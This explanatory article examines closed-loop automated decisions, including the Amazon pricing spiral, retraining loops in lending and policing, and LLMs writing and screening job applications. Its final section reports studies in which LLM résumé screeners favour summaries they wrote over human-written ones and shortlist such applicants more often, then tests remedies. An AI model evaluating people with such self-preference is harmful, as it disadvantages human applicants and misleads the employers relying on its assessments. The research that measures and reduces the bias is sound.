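# Closed-loop automated decisions in economic and social life

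## What is a closed loop of automated decisions?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or in practice settles, a decision about a person, a price or a transaction. Examples include a bank's model that turns down a loan application and a program that reprices a retailer's stock overnight. A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top of the list is also one, because the recruiter nominally chooses but the ranking settles the outcome for everyone further down. Some of these systems are machine-learning models, which developers fit to records of past cases, while others are a line or two of arithmetic.

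In a closed loop, a system's outputs become its later inputs, either directly or through others' reactions. The idea comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the opening chapter of a control textbook, calls systems closed loop when they are connected in a cycle and open loop when that cycle is broken. With a thermostat, for example, the heater warms the room, a sensor measures the temperature, and that reading switches the heater off. Engineers build such loops because feedback can keep a system steady when conditions change, though it can also make the system unstable if used badly.

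*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this vocabulary to machine-learning decisions. Programs can connect in series, where the output of one is the input of the next, or in parallel, where two programs receive the same input and their results are combined. Neither arrangement is a loop, however many programs it includes, because a loop requires an output to feed back into the process that produced it.

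### Retraining, interaction and shared software

In a retraining loop, a developer trains a model on data that the model's earlier decisions helped to produce. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it trains the next version of its model on loans that the previous version approved.

Retraining alone does not close the loop, as Pagan and colleagues point out. If every case enters the dataset whatever the decision was, the dataset grows but the decisions do not feed back into it. For example, developers may refit a rainfall model each month, but its forecasts change neither the rain nor which days the gauge records. A loop can also close without retraining. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, and an unchanged model uses that higher score the next time the borrower applies.

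In an interaction loop, two or more automated systems react to each other's outputs, and none of them has to learn. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, similarly distinguishes "direct" loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from "hidden" ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. The paper's examples of hidden loops include two investment companies whose stock-market models are connected only through the market. A bug in one model may change how the other bids. The paper describes hidden loops as the harder case. Direct loops pose a statistical problem of a kind researchers like to work on, whereas the two systems in a hidden loop may belong to firms that don't know about each other.

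A closed loop can go wrong even when neither half is faulty. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025), an early concept paper on what happens when independent systems meet, describes a dinner where the host came from a culture in which a guest's plate must never be empty, and the guest from one in which it is rude to leave food. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the paper's authors explained each person's custom to the other.

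Shared software is different from a closed loop, although people often discuss the two together. If twenty employers rent the same screening tool, an applicant who scores poorly at one will probably fare badly at the rest, because copies of the same program are processing the same input. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Monoculture correlates decisions, but the decisions run in parallel and no output feeds back as input, so removing one employer would not change the other nineteen's answers.

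Chiodo and Müller describe a hypothetical case of correlation in electricity supply, this time without common software. Each supplier separately calculates that 2 a.m. is the quietest hour and switches on its customers' car chargers and appliances then, and the simultaneous surge threatens the grid. On that first night, the suppliers make similar calculations but don't react to one another. It would become a loop on the second night if every supplier's software read the previous night's load and moved to 3 a.m. The distinction matters because correlation and loops need different remedies. A wider choice of tools might help when twenty employers use the same one, but cutting a feedback path would not.

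### Loop gain: the book about flies

Whether a loop is dangerous depends largely on its loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. The deviation grows if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The arithmetic is unusually easy to follow in a 2011 case on Amazon, because an outsider could work out two sellers' pricing rules from their prices.

A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54, and two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen told the story in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such episodes, reproduces.

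Eisen kept reloading the page and found the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival named bordeebook, about 0.2% below. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's, about 27% above. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy, counted on its better ratings to attract a buyer, and needed the margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Either rule makes commercial sense when the other seller's price doesn't change.

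One full round multiplies the price by the product of the two ratios:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

After *n* rounds, then, the price is the starting price times 1.268 to the power *n*. The formula fits what Eisen saw. If the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, the dearer one stood at about $2,198,177. Two rounds later the unrounded ratios put it at about $3,536,674, and the price he recorded was $3,536,675.57. (Chiodo and Müller retell the case with 0.9963 in place of 0.9983, which lowers the gain to about 1.266 and changes nothing of substance.)

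Eisen did not see the start of the climb, but assuming a starting price of $100 gives an idea of its length. The price reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds and $11,600 after twenty, and passes $23 million at the fifty-second. At one round a day, that would take about seven and a half weeks. The growth would not have looked alarming at first, because the book would have cost less than $3,000 for the first two weeks, which is expensive for a textbook but not absurd for a rare one.

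The climb would have stopped only if the product of the two ratios had been 1 or less. With profnath's ratio at 0.9983, bordeebook's could have been no higher than 1 ÷ 0.9983, or about 1.0017, a markup of about 0.17%. If bordeebook had kept its 27% markup, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21%. The price would have held steady at a product of exactly 1 and fallen towards zero at anything lower, because two rules that only multiply cannot settle at any other price.

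A loop of this kind settles at a sensible price only if something outside the loop, such as cost, helps set the price. If bordeebook had charged $20 plus 80% of profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.8 × 0.9983, or roughly 0.8, and bordeebook's price would have settled near $99. A price that started $10 too high would have been about $1 too high after ten rounds.

Few real systems have a fixed gain that anyone can calculate from a web page. Pagan and colleagues note that a limit in the system, such as saturation, can stabilize a loop that would otherwise run away, and that the same system may amplify changes in some conditions and dampen them in others. A loop that settles can still do harm. In one of their simulations of a recommender system, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group fell from 504 of the 1,000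 users to 89 after 10,000 steps, and the imbalance then persisted. In another simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, and data from repeated recommendations corrected the error. The simulations use invented users who follow assumed rules, but they show that stability and fairness are separate properties, and that feedback can correct a bias as well as entrench one.

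### Where the person sits

Engineers have long graded how much of a task they leave to a machine. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. Four degrees are enough for most purposes. A shopkeeper with repricing software, for example, may read its suggestions and decide on the prices herself, approve or reject each price before it takes effect, or let the prices go live and monitor them, ready to step in. Or she may only set the goal, such as the lowest price in town at a margin of 5%, and look at the accounts at the end of the month.

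Researchers use several sets of terms for a person's role in automated decisions. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, distinguish a human in the loop, who can intervene in individual decisions, from a human on the loop, who mainly monitors, and a human out of the loop, who does not intervene. They add a human in command, who decides when and how to use the system at all. The "loop" here is the decision process, which may not be a closed loop in the engineering sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The software alerts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

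The degree of human involvement matters more in a loop than in a single decision. If the shopkeeper approves every price, she can stop the loop at any round. If she only sets the goal, every later round runs without her.

A person can hold this formal role without exercising any judgement. According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the British regulator's test for meaningful involvement requires that a human can genuinely influence the outcome before it applies, and has the authority and competence to change it. A recruiter who confirms whatever the software proposes does not meet that test, even if the organisation chart names them as the decision-maker. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for systems that ask their users for permission. Reviewers often defer to software, and explaining why involves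 psychology as much as design.

Recent evidence from hiring suggests that people often have a role in a decision without exercising judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The key finding of its report, *Recruitment rewired*, is that many employers who automate recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), adds that most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The summary states the finding with more certainty than the ICO did. The ICO wrote "likely", and its evidence was unaudited and came from employers who volunteered to talk.

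This is a rough measure of adoption, since it shows current use among only a few dozen employers and gives no rate for the economy. But it casts doubt on any rate based on asking firms whether they automate decisions, because firms that mistake an automated decision for decision support will answer no.

### Automation on both sides

For a long time, mainly organisations could automate decisions. A bank could afford to build a model just to score loans, while a borrower had no equivalent. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and able to write, score and answer in ordinary language, have changed this. Letters, reviews, offers and complaints are all text, so an applicant or a shopper can use the same general-purpose model as the firm on the other side. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that takes several actions on someone's behalf, such as comparing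 offers and placing an order.

How independent these agents are depends on the definition used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, credits LLMs with new forms of autonomy but repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at its highest level, where the user only observes. The dispute matters little for interaction loops, since the two booksellers' programs formed one with virtually no autonomy.

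The number of systems that can interact matters. Chiodo and Müller observe that possible interactions grow with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Most pairs will never affect each other, and automating both sides of an interaction does not by itself create a loop. When one model writes a job application and another scores it, the two run in series and the process ends with the score. The loop closes if the applicant's software rewrites the next letter in response to the rejection, or if the employer retrains the scorer on candidates it let through.

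### Telling whether a loop matters

The first question about any suspected loop is whether it is closed in practice. A diagram shows only where an output could return as an input. A lender may never retrain its model, and a seller's software may ignore a rival's price. A simulation can show what a closed loop would do, but not whether the market contains one, because the programmer built the loop into it.

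Estimating the gain takes observations over several rounds, which Eisen had and most outsiders lack. He could have learned little from a single observation; when he first saw two new copies priced at over a million dollars each, he thought it was a joke. Where nobody can estimate the gain, it may still be possible to see whether deviations grow or shrink from one round to the next.

Finally, someone can interrupt a loop only if they can see it, have the authority to stop it, and act in time. Either Amazon seller could have stopped the price climb alone, since it needed both sellers' pricing rules. The price peaked on 18 April 2011. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Someone on one side had evidently noticed, and because the loop ran only once a day, there had been weeks to do so. Trading programs leave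 far less time. Chiodo and Müller recount that in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by about 9% and recovered almost completely within 36 minutes, while automated traders reacted to one another's orders.

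## How does a system come to learn from its own decisions?

A retraining loop has four steps. A model makes a prediction, an organisation acts on it, the action affects either what happens or what enters the records, and the developer fits the next model to those records. For example, a bank's model scores a customer as risky, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The bank then notes whether she repays and adds the result to the data for next year's model.

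The bank's decision can change the customer's behaviour. A high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so some customers default who would have repaid at a lower rate. If the bank rejects a customer, it never finds out whether she would have repaid, and such gaps in its records can mislead it even when its decisions change nobody's behaviour. A bank that recorded every outcome would avoid these gaps, but it would still have to deal with the effect of its interest rates.

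A developer can also close the loop by treating the system's decisions as outcomes. Actuaries Digital's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, which draws on a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, describes a British tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Updates to the tool counted refusals as breaches of visa rules. Officers were more likely to refuse applicants from groups that the tool rated as risky, and those refusals could then raise the groups' risk ratings further. The government dropped the tool in 2020, facing possible legal challenges over racism. The article gives no figures for how far the ratings moved.

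### Selective labels

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an organisation learns the outcome only for the people it accepted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines what can safely be claimed from such data. Its sample from the American lending platform LendingClub has 390,644 applications from 2012. The platform rejected 337,277 of them and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (about 16%) ended in default. If all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate for the whole sample would have been about 2%. If none would have, it would have been about 89%. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the repayment records alone are not enough to determine it.

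The gap also makes some mistakes easier to correct than others. If a lender accepts someone who defaults, the default enters the data and the next model will rate similar people as riskier. But if the lender rejects someone who would have repaid, no outcome enters the data to correct the mistake.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small, deliberately extreme example of how a model can go wrong when it learns only from the cases it accepted. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, and 90% of them belong to one group and 10% to another. The model has a single adjustable weight, and increasing it raises the small group's scores and lowers the large group's. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and it would accept everybody. But if it starts with any weight above zero, it rejects the large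 group. It then has outcomes only from the small group, all of whom repaid, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The lender turns away 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and has no records that would reveal the mistake. This happens without any change in anyone's behaviour.

Researchers can sometimes find out what happened to rejected applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed mortgage applicants through their credit reports, since more than 90% of them had at least one loan product on file. Two years after applying, the rejected applicants had higher default rates across products than the approved ones. This suggests that the rejections reflected real differences in risk, although someone who misses a card payment might not default on a mortgage.

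Some lenders have collected the missing outcomes by approving applicants they would normally reject. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a platform that had been approving about 44% of applications and then approved every one for three weeks. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports a Nigerian trial with 46,937 participants in which a digital lender approved a random half regardless of credit score. Deliberately making some decisions at random is also a possible remedy, but these experiments don't by themselves show whether a model gets worse with each round of retraining.

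Recent studies of credit models that learn from their own decisions rely largely on simulation. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) simulated 500 rounds of lending, retraining a scoring model on the accepted applicants and testing it on a sample of the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a method that assumes a plausible worst case for rejected applicants, and in their simulated lending market it performed almost as well as retraining with complete data. Such comparisons are easy only in a simulation, where the programmer knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Historical files are much harder to use. For example, *Hidden Tails* points out that LendingClub's files record the amount requested for a rejected application, but for an issued loan they may record a lower amount set by the credit department.

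The same gap appears wherever a model chooses which cases to investigate. An insurer confirms fraud only in the claims it investigates. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a model updated on those claims may never learn the true pattern of fraud, no matter how many claims are added. A welfare agency that picks cases this way would have the same problem, though this is an inference from the insurance research.

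### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed mix of cases and outcomes from which the data come. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. Each retraining then picks the settings with the lowest average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, on the data that the current model produced:

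θ(next) = the settings that minimise average loss on D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, or how far the data's distribution can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures that shift as the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.

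The other two terms describe the loss, which is like a bowl with the best settings at the bottom. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere. In a sharply curved bowl, a small push moves the lowest point only a little. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when the data or the settings change by one unit. A high β means a small shift in the data can tilt the bowl a lot.

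The condition means that εβ/γ, an upper limit on the loop gain, is below 1. If εβ/γ equals 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. Above 1, convergence is not guaranteed, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses, but a particular loop may still settle.

A stable model need not be a good one, and a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time for one type of case and 30% for the other. The model forecasts 50% plus θ for the first type and 50% minus θ for the other, and each forecast pushes the true chance a further 0.2θ in its own direction. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

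θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2 × θ(now)

With repeated retraining, θ moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The model then forecasts a 75% chance of heads for the first type, which matches the true chance. But its average squared error is 0.1875, while a model with θ = 1/3 would have a lower error of about 0.1833. That model would be overconfident, forecasting 83% when the true chance was 77%, but its forecasts would also move the true chance further from 50–50, making the outcomes easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this model because it tests every candidate on data produced under the current model, not on the data the candidate would produce.

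The theory measures only the prediction error of the two models, not whether they are good for the people concerned. If a bank's high interest rates push customers into default, its forecasts may match the outcomes perfectly, so the bank would find nothing wrong by comparing them.

The stable point that retraining reaches can even have the highest error of any setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which this reliably happens when the sensitivity ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. But Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for losses that don't change too abruptly with the data, the stable and the best settings are close together when sensitivity is low. Retraining is therefore reasonable when people barely react to the model, but much less reliable when they react strongly.

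Real systems may not often meet the convergence condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the early restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". A common reason is that decisions depend on a cut-off. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, a tiny change in the model can change whether a patient is treated, and so abruptly change that patient's chance of falling ill. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that an organisation can always reach stability by drawing at random from a suitable set of models, though a stable mixture, like a stable model, is not necessarily a good one.

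An organisation can test whether predictions change outcomes in a given setting. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random while collecting the training data, then comparing the outcomes, so that a developer could detect the effect before putting a model into use.

### Two districts and one patrol

Police officers record crime where they patrol, so software that sends them to places with many records can generate more records there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, each with its own colour. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. Each colour's share of the balls is both the system's estimate of where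 crime happens and the chance that the officer visits that district the next day.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, each district's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so almost all the patrols could end up in one of two identical districts. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the 11% district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

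The mechanism is easier to see in a simplified case without chance. Two districts have incident rates of 11 and 10, and the police divide each round's patrols in proportion to the previous round's records. An even split of patrols produces records of 11 to 10, so the next patrols split 52.4 to 47.6. That matches the true rates, and the police could stop there. In the next round, though, the busier district has both more incidents and more officers to record them, so the records come out at 121 to 100. The odds keep growing by the same factor:

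odds after *n* rounds = 1.1ⁿ

The split is about 72 to 28 after ten rounds and 92 to 8 after 25.

How quickly the records tilt toward one district depends on how much old data the police keep. In the simplified case they use only the last round's records, while the basic urn keeps every ball, so each new record counts for less as the total grows. If the districts have rates of 10% and 11% and start even, a rough calculation from the expected growth of the two colours suggests that the quieter district's count would have to grow more than twenty-billion-fold before the split reached 92 to 8. The urn's result is true in the limit, but at such similar rates no police force would last long enough to reach it. Real software falls somewhere between the two cases, as do the urns Ensign and colleagues also ran, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round.

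In both models, officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and patrols deter nobody. Both also leave out calls from residents, which reach the police even from districts without patrols. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for including those calls. If calls and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the 11% district in the urn model ends up with about 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. For two Oakland districts with a larger difference in estimated drug use, the formula gives about 60% instead of the correct 57%. Residents' calls therefore remove most of the distortion in these cases if people in both districts report crime equally often.

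Ensign and colleagues also tested an implementation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, in a simulation of Oakland. They retrained it every day on the previous 180 days of data. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio, even with many reported incidents. The forecasts came much closer to that ratio when the researchers discarded a larger share of patrol discoveries from the districts that patrols visited more often.

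### Evidence from police data

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in eight settings. It compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that maps where past crimes were densest. One version used the past month's records and the other used a much longer history.

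The loop appeared in hot-spot policing as well as in PredPol. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average patrol shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing did better over the 300 days but amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. However, the racial gap in patrol shares changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings. It changed slowest under the long-history map in four, which fits the arithmetic on old data. In some settings patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in the earlier Oakland work. The simulation treats crimes known to the police as the true total, so past patrol patterns may already have shaped its starting point.

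There is less evidence from actual patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. According to Semsar and colleagues' summary, the trial found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of day. But it did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use. Also, if the analysts' choices followed past records too, both kinds of day could share the same bias.

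Other trials tested whether forecasting reduces crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. It also notes that several researchers on a more favourable 2015 study had a financial stake in PredPol. These trials help show whether the software is worth buying, but not whether its errors grow over time. The runaway loop is well established mathematically, but the field trials have not confirmed it.

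### Competing for customers

A retraining loop can also run through customers' choices. A company that predicts well for certain people attracts more of them, and their data then improve its model for people like them. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) simulated this with several predictors that used the same learning method and started with small random samples. Each new user chose one predictor, and only that predictor received the user's data.

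The result depended on how well users could tell which predictor was right for them. When they chose at random, all the predictors performed about equally well. When users were very likely to choose a correct one, small differences in the starting data led the predictors to specialise. On a dataset of five hand postures, four competing neural networks each became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. On an income dataset, one of eight competitors came to specialise in men and another in women. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), a university news article on the work, quotes Ginart as saying that this specialisation comes from the dynamics of competition and not from a business decision.

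Specialisation lowered each predictor's accuracy on the general population, compared with a version in which the winner received a random person's data. This could matter to a lender that wanted to expand beyond its usual customers. Specialisation was not always bad for users, because they could go to the predictor that suited them. In one series of runs on the posture data, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competing predictors. With fewer, users had less choice, and with more, each predictor had too little data to learn from.

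The experiments used real datasets in a simulated market. Their assumption that only the chosen company learns anything is too strict for credit, because a credit report shows a bank how people it has never served have handled loans from other lenders.

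## What happens when AI both writes and screens job applications?

Hiring could form a loop. LLMs make it quick to write a tailored letter, so people send more applications. Employers can't read them all, so they use software to choose which ones a recruiter sees. Applicants could then learn what gets past the software and have their LLMs write that way, which would make letters harder to tell apart and give employers more reason to automate. There is good evidence that applications have multiplied, but very little on how applicants adapt to screening software.

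The most detailed record comes from Freelancer.com, a platform where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compared coding jobs posted before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The average number of applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7. The number that employers considered, judging by their clicks, rose less, from about 12 per job to 17.

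The ease of writing applications with LLMs probably explains only part of this increase. In the sample, the number of jobs fell by 17% and the number of applicants rose by 46%, while the average freelancer sent only 23% more applications. LLMs may have attracted some of the new applicants, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how many. Whatever its cause, the crowding itself pushes freelancers to apply more. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, so a freelancer who wanted as much work as before had to send about 2.2 times as many applications.

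Freelancer.com ranks applications automatically, but mainly by the freelancer's reputation and past work, and ignores the text of the proposal. Rewriting a proposal therefore can't improve its rank, so the study doesn't show how applicants respond to software that reads what they write. The evidence that employers elsewhere use such software comes largely from surveys. One of these, by the résumé-building site ResumeBuilder.com, carried the headline prediction that seven in ten companies would use AI in hiring in 2025.

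### Why a tailored letter used to be informative

Employers can't observe ability directly, so they look for things that able people find easier to do. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory of signalling in 1973. Suppose a tailored proposal adds $2 to what a freelancer can expect to earn from an application. A good programmer quickly sees what the job needs and spends $1 worth of time on the proposal. A weaker one has to puzzle over the posting and spends $4 worth. Only the good programmer finds tailoring worthwhile, so an employer can take a tailored proposal as a sign of ability even if the text is unremarkable. If an LLM cuts the cost to a few cents for both, both will tailor their proposals and the employer will learn nothing from the tailoring.

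Galdin and Silbert tested whether proposals had worked this way, using about 61,000 job postings and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM score the proposals from 0 to 18, giving double weight to signs that the freelancer had read the posting and understood the task. A proposal lost its tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. They also measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the posting and the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

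In that earlier period, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between proposals, improved a freelancer's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. This was a large effect, since the jobs had budgets of $30 to $250. Employers responded mainly to tailoring, and much less to general qualities such as good grammar and professional tone. Between late March and July 2024, the same increase in score helped only as much as lowering the bid by $14.85.

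Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but by 2024 this relationship had disappeared. The time freelancers spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star finish, but employers can't see that time, and the score no longer reliably reflected it. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

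To estimate how AI changes who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the period before ChatGPT, inferring each freelancer's ability and costs from their bids and effort. They then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and gave employers no useful information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they lost out when employers had to choose mostly on price. Ratings and other visible characteristics helped employers little, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

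Average wages in the simulation fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected, since lower wages made up for hiring less able people. But the simulation removes the signal completely, while real employers in 2024 still valued a better proposal more than half as much as they had earlier. It also gives employers no substitute, such as a test or a trial task. The 19% and 14% figures are therefore best read as estimates of the effect of losing the signal completely, not as measurements of what happened after 2022.

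Cui, Dias and Ye also studied Freelancer.com in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They agree that cover letters became less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The matching result fits Galdin and Silbert's model, which predicts only a 1.5% drop in the hiring rate and a much larger change in who gets hired. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the model's predicted 5% fall. Cui, Dias and Ye also suggest that the damage could be greater in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

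*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people. However, an earlier study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring, and Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that its results contradict the signalling account.

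*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows with a theoretical model that applicants' access to generative AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. It might decrease them, for example, if able applicants had been losing out because they wrote poorly in a second language.

### Do AI screeners prefer their own writing?

When an LLM reads the applications, its preferences about writing also matter. A 2025 study by Laurito and others, summarised in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), found that LLMs rate LLM-written text above human-written text in several kinds of decision. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of an LLM to rate text it wrote above comparable text by a person or another model.

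Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured LLMs' self-preference with 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before LLMs were common. They removed each résumé's executive summary, the short paragraph where applicants describe their strengths, and had LLMs write replacements from the rest of the document. To keep length from deciding the result, they asked for summaries of about 32 to 84 words, the middle range of the originals. Each LLM then saw only its own summary and the original for the same person, and had to pick the stronger one.

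Eight of the nine LLMs picked their own summaries more often, with gaps of 26 to 98 percentage points between the two selection rates. This could simply mean that the LLMs wrote better summaries, so Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If *p* is the probability that an LLM picks its own summary when the two are equal on these features, then

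bias = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The five larger LLMs had a bias of 67% to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest, at 82%, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9% of the time. Pagan and colleagues understate the result by describing the 67–82% as the share of choices that went to the LLM's own text.

Because features like vocabulary and tone are imperfect measures of quality, Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three LLMs in this test still favoured their own summaries when the human judges preferred the original. The bias persisted, although it was generally weaker, when the LLMs only polished a person's summary instead of writing a new one.

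The results were much less consistent when an LLM compared its own writing with another LLM's. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 15.5% against Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and 12% against GPT-4o, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. None of the biases between LLMs was statistically significant when Xu and colleagues used the human judgements instead, though each comparison had only three judges. Much of the large bias against human writing may therefore be a general preference for LLM-written text, as in Laurito's study. The experiment can't separate that from self-preference, because no LLM had to choose between a person's summary and one by a different LLM.

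Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting 30 times in each of the 24 occupations. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the LLM doing the shortlisting. The LLM chose four of the ten résumés for interview, so without bias it would pick two with each type of summary on average. Résumés with the LLM's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. At the top of that range, they took about 2.5 of the four places, if 60% means 1.6 times as likely. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

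Real employers don't receive two versions of each application. The size of the advantage would also depend on how many applicants used the favoured LLM, since they can't all gain at one another's expense.

### Reducing self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to judge only the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two much smaller LLMs that had little self-preference.

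| Evaluator | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The paper's introduction reports reductions of 17% to 63% of the original bias, but its detailed results include a 71% reduction for LLaMA 3.3 with the vote. The instruction requires almost no extra resources, but its effect depends heavily on the LLM. It removed 62% of LLaMA 3.3's bias but only 17% of DeepSeek-V3's.

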